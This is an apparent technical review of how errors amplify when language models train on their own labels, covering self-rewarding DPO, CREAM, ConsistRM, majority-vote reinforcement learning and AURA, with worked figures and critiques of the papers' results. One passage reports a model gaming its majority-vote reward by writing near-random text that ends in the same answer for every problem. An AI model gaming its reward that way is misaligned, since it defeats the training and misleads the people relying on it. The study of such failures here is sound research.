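Researchers who train image classifiers call this feedback confirmation bias. It arises when a network trains on pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions for unlabelled examples. Dong-Hyun Lee helped to popularize this technique in 2013. Arazo and colleagues explain that training on incorrect pseudo-labels increases the network's confidence in them and makes the network harder to change later. They take the term from earlier work, including the "mean teacher" method that Antti Tarvainen and Harri Valpola proposed in 2017, in which the labels come from a second network whose parameters are a running average of the first network's. CREAM similarly uses the previous round's model as a second opinion. Both methods are limited because their two models share most of their history.

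One remedy is to keep human labels in every batch. When pseudo-labelled examples greatly outnumber human-labelled ones, they dominate the loss. With 500 labelled images out of 50,000 and batches of 100, a batch contains one human label on average, so Arazo and colleagues set a minimum number of human labels per batch. Preference loops can develop the same imbalance. If SPA reused its 2,000 seed pairs in every round, they would make up about 20% of the data in the first round but only about 6% in the third. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that confirmation bias gets worse with fewer labels, and that its severity also depends on the accuracy of early pseudo-labels. This suggests that if only a few human labels can be collected, most should be collected before the first round, although later labels are still needed to detect new errors.

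### How a bias spreads to uncertain pairs

An 80% confidence filter from the first round would have kept the 60% label out of training and stopped the recursion. Training on other pairs could still have changed that label, because the judge uses the same parameters for every verdict.

Suppose the judge's log-odds for a pair are u times the difference in quality plus v times the difference in length, with u = 1 and v = 0.2. In one pair, the better answer is 2 units higher in quality and 2 units longer. Its log-odds are 2.4, so the judge prefers it with 92% confidence. In another pair, the better answer is 0.5 units higher in quality but 2 units shorter. Its log-odds are 0.1, so the judge prefers it with only 52% confidence.

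An 80% filter accepts only the first pair. Quality and length favour the same answer there by the same amount, so training on it raises u and v equally. If each round adds 0.3 to both, the probabilities given to the better answer change as follows:

| | u | v | Confident pair | Uncertain pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 0.2 | 92% | 52% |
| After round 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 97% | 41% |
| After round 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 99% | 31% |
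| After round 4 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 99.9% | 15% |

Every label used in the first four rounds of training was correct. After those rounds, the judge prefers the worse answer in the second pair with 85% confidence, so this wrong label now passes the filter.

Filtering by confidence encourages this. When quality and length favor different answers, their effects partly cancel out and confidence tends to be low, so the filter removes many of the pairs that could have taught the model to tell quality from length. Some would remain, such as pairs in which a short answer is far better than a long one, and these could lower v again if the data contains enough of them.

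Zhou and colleagues observe that a language model's internal reward model tends to favour longer answers, as separate reward models do. They subtract a penalty proportional to answer length from the scores before using them. Answers grow longer under SPA, as they would if a length preference were spreading, but this isn't proof because better answers can also be longer.

### When the answers drift away from the judge

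Verdicts can get worse even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose later answers differ more in length, so that the better answer in the uncertain pair above is 4 units shorter instead of 2. The original judge's log-odds for the better answer then fall from 0.1 to −0.3, so it prefers the worse answer with 57% confidence. A calibration test on the earlier answers wouldn't reveal this.

Kumar and colleagues analysed a similar problem for classifiers. Their data shift a little at each step, and only the first step comes with human labels. At every later step, the current classifier labels the new data and a new classifier trains on those labels. They limit the size of the classifier's weights to R, which makes it keep a margin of 1/R between its decision boundary and the data. If the data in each class move by at most ρ, and ρ is less than this margin, then with high probability

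new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · old loss + α* + sampling error

where α* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier can reach on the new data. The loss lies between 0 and 1. The factor in front of the old loss is 2 even when the data don't move, and it grows without limit as the shift approaches the margin.

The upper bound only limits how fast errors can grow, but Kumar and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data. In these cases, the loss after 2T steps is at least ½ · 2^T times the starting loss, until it reaches 0.5. A starting loss of 0.02 would grow to at least 0.08 after six steps and 0.32 after ten.

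In the same theory, a classifier that is perfect at the start can be wrong about everything two shifts later, and training on its own labels for that final data doesn't help. If it instead adapts at each step, it can stay perfect, provided that some allowed classifier separates the classes at every step and there is enough data. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) also notes that a large shift between steps can degrade the pseudo-labels and harm the final classifier. For self-training on preferences, this favours many small updates, with fresh answers each time, over a few large ones.

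The analogy is imperfect because the shift in these proofs comes from outside the model, whereas in a preference loop the model causes the shift by writing the answers. If the judge favours longer answers, training makes the answers longer, which can widen the length differences that mislead the judge.

### When self-training corrects errors

Training on imperfect labels can, under some conditions, produce a model with fewer errors than the labels. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* for classifiers whose loss rewards agreement with the pseudo-labels and penalizes different predictions for neighbouring examples, such as an image and a slightly altered copy.

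The theorem needs the wrong labels to be a minority of less than a third in every class. It also needs each class to be well connected: if we take any group of examples from a class that is no larger than the share of errors allowed there, the group's neighbourhood must be more than three times as large as the group. Finally, neighbours should rarely belong to different classes. Let μ be the share of examples that break this last rule, and let c be the smaller of two numbers, the expansion factor of the neighbourhoods and 1 divided by the highest error rate in any class. The new error rate is then at most

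2/(c − 1) · old error rate + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, neighbourhoods are six times as large as the original groups and μ is zero, the error rate falls to 4% or less. If the conditions still hold in the next round, it falls to 1.6% or less.

The proof works because a small group of wrong labels has many correctly labelled neighbours. To keep the wrong labels, the model would have to extend them to those neighbours or treat similar examples differently. Either would incur a larger training penalty than overruling the wrong labels. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a related result, that linear classifiers also converge to the correct rule if they start from a suitable point.

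In preference data, the two classes are "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better", and a pair's neighbours might be the same pair with slightly reworded answers. Random errors would usually have correctly labelled neighbours, but a judge that prefers a worse answer because it is far longer will probably still prefer it after some rewording, since the lengths hardly change. Errors from this length bias can form an isolated group in which the pairs' neighbours are mislabelled too. The expansion condition then fails, even if the group contains only 5% of all pairs.

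Making neighbours that differ in length, for example by cutting padding from the longer answer, could connect the group to the rest. But if the padding made that answer worse, cutting it may change which answer is better, which would violate the condition on neighbours. Ordinary DPO also has no term that rewards consistency between neighbouring pairs, so a self-training loop would have to add one before the theorem could apply.

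### Sharpening towards the most probable answer

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that self-training can help even if a model cannot gain information from its own output, because the model may already contain knowledge that is hard to extract. Finding the most probable answer to a prompt is NP-hard in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. A model can therefore be better at recognizing good answers than at writing them, and self-training can narrow this gap. The paper calls this sharpening, because it shifts probability towards the answers that the model itself scores highest.

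The simplest score is the answer's log-probability under the starting model. With a drift penalty of β, the best trade-off makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old one raised to the power 1 + 1/β. If β is 1, this means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one.

Suppose we repeat this, with the latest model as both scorer and reference. The result depends heavily on how probability is distributed among the wrong answers. For example, suppose the model answers each of two mathematics problems correctly 30% of the time. On the first problem, seven wrong answers have a probability of 10% each. On the second, one wrong answer has a probability of 40% and three others have 10% each.

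| Probability of the correct answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven scattered wrong answers | 30% | 56% | 92% | 99.9% |
| One common wrong answer | 30% | 32% | 24% | 9% |

On the first problem, self-training turns a model that is usually wrong into one that is nearly always right. On the second, the probability of the correct answer rises slightly at first, because the rare wrong answers become less likely, and then falls as the common wrong answer replaces it. A team that checked only the first round would see improvement on both problems. The model also becomes more confident in its most probable answer on both, so the team couldn't use rising confidence to tell them apart.

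Huang and colleagues prove that self-training can concentrate nearly all the probability on the starting model's top answer for most prompts. The number of samples this takes grows with the average of 1/π(y*|x), where y* is that top answer, so the starting model must give it a reasonable probability. Their DPO-based version also needs a clear gap between the top answer and the next. Both conditions can still hold when a shared bias makes the top answer a bad one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the top answer is good. They don't prove this, but they cite the success of earlier self-training experiments as support.

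He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, which studies reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The reward comes from the model's own certainty or from a majority vote among its answers. In their framework, all such rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, which helps if its initial confidence matches correctness and fails badly if it doesn't. Their analysis excludes general self-rewarding methods like Yuan and colleagues', so the theory applies to those only by analogy. Their experiments show accuracy rising and then falling, and *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that pseudo-labels become steadily less accurate before such a collapse.

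### A guarantee for repeated self-rewarding

Huang and colleagues' theorem covers one round of training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the analysis to many rounds, in which the reward is always the log-probability under the current model. It bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most probable answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

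1/(γδ√n) · (1/√c + √κ₀/s)

n is the number of pairs per round, and κ₀ is the average of 1/π(y*|x) for the starting model. The divisor s is 1 after one round and grows exponentially with further rounds, so the influence of κ₀ shrinks. The constant c is the lowest probability that any model in the loop assigns to its top answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the next. Both must be positive in every round. The theorem also assumes a weak drift penalty and a class of models that includes the best solution.

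A weak starting model still matters through c, even as the influence of κ₀ fades. The paper presents this fading as a safeguard against a flawed initial model that amplifies its own biases, but additional rounds can at most halve the bound. The definition of c covers the starting model too, so none of that model's top answers can have a probability below c. This means √κ₀ can never exceed 1/√c, so the term that fades is never the larger of the two.

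For long answers, c is also extremely small. If the most probable answer has 300 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, its total probability is about 2 in 100 trillion. With γδ near 1, each round would then need roughly 50 trillion pairs before the bound ruled anything out.

The larger problem is that the guarantee covers only the model's certainty, not whether its answers are correct. A model that gives 99% probability to a wrong answer on every prompt counts as a complete success. A shared bias needn't break any of the theorem's assumptions, because a biased model can favour one answer by a wide margin in every round. The loop would then make the model more certain of its biased choice, and a weight based on that certainty would rise too.

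## What experiments with repeated self-training show

Under the proofs in the previous section, self-training can either remove errors or amplify them. After every round, an ideal experiment would record how confident the model is in its labels and how many of them are correct. Most experiments report only each round's benchmark scores, which can fall for reasons other than bad labels.

### CREAM over five rounds

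In one of the longer comparisons, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 and Llama 2 models of about 7 billion parameters on 3,400 human-written examples, then trained them on unlabelled prompts. In each round, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, ranked them by implicit reward, and trained on the best and worst as a preference pair. The baseline used this ranking as a hard label. CREAM also ranked the answers with the previous round's model and softened the labels when the two rankings disagreed.

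CREAM measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. It then computes a consistency rate

C = average over all prompts of (τ + 1)/2

which is the share of pairs on which the two versions agree. C serves as the soft label in DPO.

The scores below are average accuracies on four sets of multiple-choice questions and GSM8K, so they measure correctness rather than preference. The training prompts include questions from the same five sources. The external judge is InternLM2, a reward model that also had access to the correct answers.

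| Model and labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, hard labels | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% | 79.32% | 75.55% | 68.59% |
| Llama 3, CREAM | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% | 83.65% | 83.08% | 82.73% |
| Llama 3, external judge | 80.24% | 83.09% | 82.12% | – | – | – |
| Llama 2, hard labels | 49.35% | 48.00% | 40.08% | – | – | – |
| Llama 2, CREAM | 49.35% | 48.83% | 50.51% | – | – | – |
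| Llama 2, external judge | 49.35% | 58.86% | 59.35% | – | – | – |

With hard labels, Llama 3's score hardly changed for two rounds and then fell 12 points over the next three, so an experiment that stopped after the second round would have missed the decline. CREAM prevented most of this decline, although the model stopped improving after the third round.

These results are weaker evidence for confidence weights than they seem, because CREAM gives every pair in a round the same soft label. Wang and colleagues explain the method as learning less from individual doubtful pairs, but their algorithm averages the consistency rate over the whole dataset before using it, so the resulting weight can't be used to decide which of two conflicting labels to trust. CREAM's success suggests that training less hard on self-generated labels in general helps.

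The team also replaced the measured rate with a constant chosen from values between 0.1 and 0.9. Llama 3 then reached 81.29% after the second round, two points lower than with CREAM. This gap is puzzling because the measured rate in that round was 0.92, close to the 0.9 that was among the constants. The difference may come from the first round, when the measured rate was lower, or from chance.

The paper also gives two first-round rates for what seems to be the same comparison, 0.39 in one table and 0.73 in another. A soft label of 0.39 pushes the margin towards log(0.39/0.61) = −0.45, so the model would learn to prefer the answer it had just ranked last. But accuracy rose by 1.5 points in that round, compared with 0.75 for hard labels. If 0.39 is the right figure, the first-round gain can't be evidence that the labels were correct.

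A low rate in the first round would be weak evidence about label quality. Because the initial model has no predecessor, CREAM ranks the answers by their plain log-probability under that model. The implicit reward subtracts this same log-probability, so an answer that is high in one ranking tends to be low in the other, regardless of its quality.

Wang and colleagues' theorem shows that the loss converges, but not that the labels improve. Each round first chooses the labels that minimize the loss for the current model, then updates the model to minimize the loss for those labels. Neither step can raise the loss, and the loss can't fall below zero, so its values converge. The proof assumes the answers stay the same, but the model writes new ones each round. The proof also applies to the loop with hard labels, whose accuracy fell to 68.59%.

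### Whether successive versions are independent judges

CREAM uses the previous version of the model to check the current version's labels. But the current version has just trained on the previous version's labels, so agreement between the two versions partly measures how well that training worked.

This agreement may be only weak evidence that a label is right, judging by Wang and colleagues' figures. In the second round, the two versions agreed on 92% of pairs, but the models' rankings were right on at most 70% of test pairs. If each version were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, and the labels they agreed on would be right 0.49/0.58 = 84% of the time. At the same accuracy but with 92% agreement, both would be right on 66% of pairs and both wrong on 26%. A label they agreed on would then be right 0.66/0.92 = 72% of the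 time, hardly more often than a label from one version alone.

Used as a soft label, 0.92 would therefore be about 20 points too high. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and the best and worst of five answers should be easier to tell apart than an average pair. Still, this is close to the failure that premise 4 has to exclude, because the loop's measured confidence rose between rounds without comparable evidence that the labels had become more accurate.

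Without soft labels, successive versions agreed on only 39% and then 46% of pairs. These figures are doubtful because they correspond to a τ of −0.22 and −0.08, while the paper reports Spearman correlations of 0.36 and 0.50 for the same rankings. With five answers and no ties, an average τ of −0.22 rules out a positive Spearman correlation.

In the first round, the weaker model, Llama 2, did better when consistency was measured against the external judge, which is more independent than the model's own earlier version. The model still produced the labels itself. Llama 2 averaged 50.2% over the five benchmarks with the external judge, compared with 48.8% with its earlier version. For Llama 3, the two approaches were practically equal, at 81.6% and 81.7%. This test could show little of what an external judge can contribute, because only a single number passes from the judge to the training loss.

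Comparing successive versions can still detect near-ties, whose order may change at random between rounds. It can't detect a preference that both versions share, such as one for longer answers. Giving each pair its own weight doesn't remove this problem. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a method called AIPO, which weights samples by their agreement with the reference model and discards low-quality samples that conflict. In repeated DPO, the reference model is usually the previous version.

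### Two reward signals in one model

Comparing a model's grades with its implicit rewards might be a better check than comparing two successive versions of the model, because grades and implicit rewards involve different kinds of computation. Zhou and colleagues compared the two signals in Mistral 7B over three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The signals disagreed on 50.0%, 48.6% and 48.3% of the pairs from the latest training round, and on 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of new pairs.

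The grades and the implicit rewards disagreed about as often as two coin tosses would. If the grades are right with probability a, the implicit rewards are right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then the two signals agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). This equals one half only if a or b is one half. So either at least one signal was no better than chance, or the errors were not independent and each signal tended to be right where the other was wrong.

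The figures for pairs the model had already trained on are especially worrying. Zhou and colleagues assume that the implicit reward mostly reproduces its training labels, which came from the previous version's grades. If so, the new version's grades contradict about half of the old version's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the new grades may be more accurate. But if the two versions make independent errors, one version's grades must be close to random, and if it is the old version, so were the training labels.

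Their remedy, SCIR, labels each pair again at every training step. It uses a pair for DPO only if both signals rank the same answer higher, and it adds a loss that brings the two signals' probabilities closer. After a starting phase with 2,000 judging examples, they ran three rounds of 4,000 prompts each. They report a 14% improvement in the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and better results than the self-rewarding baselines.

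SCIR also averages the judge's predictions over two prompt templates and both answer orders, and penalizes long answers, so the main result doesn't isolate the benefit of requiring agreement. Agreement is a useful filter only while the two signals can fail separately, and the extra loss makes shared errors more likely by training the signals to match.

### A judge that learns from its own past verdicts

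Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, trained a judge without human labels by combining its current votes with its past labels. The judge reads two answers, writes a critique and chooses one. It does this eight times for each pair. Let a vote count as +1 for one answer and −1 for the other. The new label is the sign of

average of the eight current votes + average of the pair's past labels

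and the judge earns a reward when its verdict matches this label. If the sum is zero, the pair gives no reward. In an example from the paper, the current votes average −0.2 and the past labels average 0.5, so the past labels decide.

This rule makes the first label very hard to change. If the initial model labels a pair +1, the average of past labels starts at 1. The current votes can cancel that only if all eight oppose it, and the pair then has no label for that pass. Reversing the label takes at least one more pass with enough opposing votes. Liang, Liu and colleagues made only four passes over the data, so their method is close to using the initial model as a fixed judge.

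The scores below are averages over five benchmarks of preference judgements. The critique reward is a small bonus for critiques that resemble the judge's other critiques of the same pair.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Current majority vote only | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Current votes and past labels | 70.3 | 72.2 |
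| The same with critique reward (ConsistRM) | 71.0 | 73.5 |

Using past labels improved on the majority vote by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Surprisingly, ConsistRM also did better than training with human labels, but nearly all of the 4B model's lead came from one benchmark. It scored 56.1 on JudgeBench, compared with 51.1 for human labels, and its average lead on the other four benchmarks was only about 0.2 points. A judge gets credit on this version of JudgeBench only if it is right in both answer orders, so more stable verdicts can raise its score even if its judgement doesn't improve. The 8B model's lead was more evenly spread and included 2.3 points on human votes from Chatbot Arena.

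ConsistRM therefore shows that a judge can improve a little by training on its own stable labels. It tests only half of the self-training loop, though, because the judge never writes the answers it compares. The pairs stay the same from one pass to the next, so the answers can't drift towards ones that exploit the judge's errors.

### Calibration from one round to the next

Studies that directly measure calibration in each round mostly use questions with a correct answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In each round, the model comments on its previous answer and revises it. They report that ECE tends to rise over the rounds as the models become more overconfident.

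The model's parameters stay the same between rounds, so this is not evidence about repeated training. The researchers also tested fine-tuned models, but they fine-tuned each one once, on existing self-correction data, before the rounds of prompting began. Fine-tuning improved Llama 2's calibration and worsened the other model's.

Both models were also very badly calibrated. Llama 2's ECE peaked at about 70 points, and the DeepSeek model's was higher. An overconfident model with an ECE of 70 points is right at most 30% of the time, and guessing among MMLU's four options gives 25%. These results therefore don't show how repeated revision affects a competent model's calibration.

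Huang, Li and colleagues also tried recalibrating the models with temperature scaling, but their paper is inconsistent about the best time to do so. In the abstract, they recommend recalibrating after every round, while in the introduction they report the lowest ECE from recalibrating once, after the last round. It is therefore unclear from the paper whether a self-training loop needs recalibration after every round.

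### Majority votes that become confident and wrong

Experiments with majority votes come closer to the feedback that premise 4 excludes, because the model trains on its own labels, but they concern correct answers rather than preferences. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve each mathematics problem 32 times. They used the most common final answer as the label and gave every solution that reached it a reward of 1. The average reward is therefore the share of votes for the winning answer, which is also a measure of the model's confidence.

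On two of the three training sets, MATH and old AIME competition problems, the model's best accuracy on new tests matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose at a similar rate at first but peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the model trained with correct answers kept improving. Training on MATH also collapsed when it continued for more than two passes through the data.

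The collapse coincided with a sudden jump in the average reward, so the model agreed with itself more as its accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues found that the outputs had become essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer for every problem. This maximizes the reward, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Vote shares are useless as weights at this point because every wrong answer has nearly unanimous support.

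*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority-vote rewards drive the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. This is the same sharpening effect as in the previous section's example, where one wrong answer was common. The proof doesn't explain the identical answers across problems, which require the model to find a shortcut that works on every problem.

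An experiment in *When Self-Belief Misleads* shows that wrong labels cause the collapse. It compared training with correct answers, with majority-vote labels, and with majority-vote labels after removing the wrong ones. With all the majority-vote labels, performance rose and then deteriorated quickly. Removing the wrong labels kept it stable, which should not have happened if the collapse came simply from training too long on the model's own solutions. Identifying the wrong labels requires the correct answers, so this is not a remedy for unlabelled data.

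The collapse is common but doesn't always happen. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that, of several combinations of models and subjects, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH stayed stable under prolonged training with majority votes. The same model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was self-certainty, which measures how far its next-token probabilities are from uniform. On science questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's majority-vote reward jumped before its performance fell, as in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment.

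The contrast between the two rewards fits He and colleagues' distinction between certainty within one solution and agreement across several. A model can increase its certainty by writing more predictable text, without even settling on an answer. To increase agreement, it has to reach the same answer in more of its solutions, which is harder to do without solving the problem, at least until it learns to always give a fixed answer.

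Several newer methods try to stop the feedback early. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), TTRL-Guard monitors whether correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes fixed. Co-Rewarding requires agreement across related questions and uses a slowly changing teacher. *SpeCal* (2026) is the closest to a confidence weight because it adjusts how strongly self-generated rewards affect training according to their reliability. The survey warns that such safeguards reduce confirmation bias but still depend on the model's own distribution of answers.

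### What differed in the runs that kept improving

Some preference loops improved in every round that their developers ran, while others collapsed.

| Run | Preference data at the start | Judge | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | 1,630 grading examples | Current model | 2 | Rising |
| Kim and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 2,000 labelled pairs | Current model | 3 | Rising, with longer answers |
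| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3, hard labels | None | Current model | 5 | Falling after round 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3, CREAM | None | Current model, soft labels | 5 | Peak in round 3 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 2, external judge | None | Fixed reward model | 2 | Rising |

**Seed labels.** The two loops whose scores rose with the current model as judge both started with data about preferences or grading. Wang and colleagues' models started with only examples of good answers, so their implicit reward in the first round measured how much fine-tuning on those examples had raised an answer's probability. It had no training in telling better answers from worse ones. This could explain the poor labels, but the experiments also differ in model size, judging method and benchmarks, so the effect of the seed data is uncertain.

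New prompts alone don't prevent collapse. At 16 problems per step, Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked on DAPO after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, at most about halfway through its first pass, so it began to decline while still seeing new problems. Reusing prompts may still make collapse worse. Wang and colleagues had about 21,000 prompts, but each of their five rounds used roughly 9,600, so the later rounds must have repeated some unless the team added more. The steepest decline with hard labels came in those later rounds.

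The largest contrast in the table of CREAM results is for Llama 2, which after two rounds scored 59.35% with the external judge and 40.08% with its own hard labels. This shows how much label quality matters, but not that keeping the judge fixed helps, because the external judge was not only fixed but also more accurate, and it had access to the correct answers. A test of a fixed judge would freeze the initial model and use it to label every later round. ConsistRM comes close to this, but only with fixed pairs.

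Good labels don't guarantee steady improvement either. Llama 3's average fell from 83.09% to 82.12% in its second round with the external judge, almost entirely because GSM8K accuracy dropped from 80.82% to 76.04%. So a similar drop in a self-training loop would not prove that its labels had worsened.

Two or three rounds of improvement are weak evidence that a self-training loop is stable. Llama 3 with hard labels was still above its starting point after two rounds, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made most of its progress before it collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small validation set with correct answers to decide when to stop. For preference data, the equivalent would be a set of response pairs from recent versions of the model, labelled by humans.

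Improvement after self-training doesn't prove that the labels are right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that it is still unsettled when majority votes can replace verified answers. It cites studies in which models improved with spurious rewards or because test problems had leaked into their training data. Many of the successful experiments use Qwen models and mathematics benchmarks, so their results may not apply to open-ended preferences.

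### Amplified errors and other causes of decline

The majority-vote experiments show the feedback most clearly. The model's confidence rises, its accuracy falls, its labels become less accurate before the collapse, and removing the wrong labels prevents the collapse. None of the preference experiments above shows all of this.

Llama 3's decline with hard labels is consistent with the same process, but part of it may come from training too aggressively. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss on every pair by 0.25, which behaves much like a smaller learning rate, the second round ended at 81.32% instead of 80.71%. Penalizing changes in the probability ratios gave 81.81%. Both methods avoided the small drop in that round, although neither identifies bad labels. The differences are close to what chance could produce, and Wang and colleagues did not report results for either method in the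 later rounds, when performance collapsed.

Other loops stop improving because the pairs no longer teach the model anything. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) finds that the preferred and rejected answers become more similar over successive rounds of self-rewarding. The DPO gradient depends on the difference between the gradients of their log-probabilities:

−β · σ(r̂(B) − r̂(A)) · (∇ log π(A|x) − ∇ log π(B|x))

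If A and B become nearly identical, the last factor approaches zero, and so does the gradient. Training then slows even if every label is correct. That paper's remedy is to keep using rejected answers from the initial model, so that the two sides of a pair stay different.

This mechanism can explain a plateau but not a collapse, since a vanishing gradient would leave the model unchanged. The mechanism would also make labels less reliable over time, because similar answers are hard to rank. A team that sees both a plateau and falling label accuracy therefore can't tell which came first unless it tests the judge on a fixed set of pairs as well as on new ones.

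*TPMM-DPO* attributes accumulating errors in repeated DPO to noisy labels and to updating the reference model in every round. This fits the recursion in the previous section, where each update resets the margin to zero and lets confidence keep growing. An experiment could test this explanation by keeping the labels the same and changing only whether the reference model is updated. A separate test, more important to the case for confidence weights, would give each pair its own weight and compare the weights with human verdicts after every round.

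### Adding human labels where trust is low

Wrong labels drive the collapse, so one response is to ask humans about the most doubtful ones. *When Self-Belief Misleads* does this for mathematics by obtaining correct answers to selected problems. In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to preferences by estimating how likely a judge's verdict is to match a human's and correcting the verdicts that probably don't.

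1. A frozen reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers. AURA represents a pair by the difference between the lists for the preferred and rejected answers.
2. A small network learns from the human-checked pairs to predict whether the judge is right about a pair. It also trains on its own confident predictions for unchecked pairs.
3. AURA adjusts each prediction using nearby pairs and trusted examples. A "transport" step then passes evidence from trusted examples to uncertain pairs nearby, with a limit on how much it can pass at once.
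4. Humans check pairs where the estimate is uncertain or influential, and the process repeats until the estimates settle.

The test data came from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. The table below shows how often judge verdicts on coding questions matched human preferences, before and after correction. The best baseline is the most accurate of four standard methods that learned from human labels on 20% of the pairs.

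| Judge | Before | AURA | Human labels for AURA | Best baseline | Human labels for baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.92% | 67.20% | 101 | 63.23% | 590 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.73% | 77.74% | 279 | 59.20% | 1,777 |

Qwen2.5-7B went from barely better than chance to well above the corrected GPT-5.4. The human labels alone can't account for this gain. They cover about 3% of the pairs, so correcting the judge's verdicts on those pairs would add at most about 3 points. Much of the information may come from the frozen reward model, which would have learned from human preferences beforehand. The result also varied by nearly 10 points between runs.

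Having humans check low-trust pairs rather than random ones contributed little. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, AURA raised accuracy from 63.55% to 66.88% when humans checked low-trust pairs, and to 66.35% when they checked random pairs. With an untrained network, random checks did better, at 66.13% compared with 64.72%. These results suggest that having some human labels and spreading their information carefully matters more than choosing the most doubtful pairs.

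The transport step mattered far more. Without it, accuracy fell to 53.40% with the other parts intact, and to 39.72% when the method also updated its trust using only the network's own predictions. Reversing all the judge's verdicts would have given 36.45%. AURA learns from its own estimates in a loop, and without a limit on how evidence spreads, it came close to treating all the judge's verdicts as wrong. Its convergence theorem does not rule this out, because it shows that the estimates settle on mutually consistent values, which need not be true.

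AURA has not solved the problem for self-training, because the judge in these experiments never changes and no model trains on the corrected labels. Like SCOPE, AURA would need human labels for new answers in every round of self-training. At the 3% labeling rate AURA used for Qwen2.5-7B, a round as large as Wang and colleagues' would need about 300 human labels.
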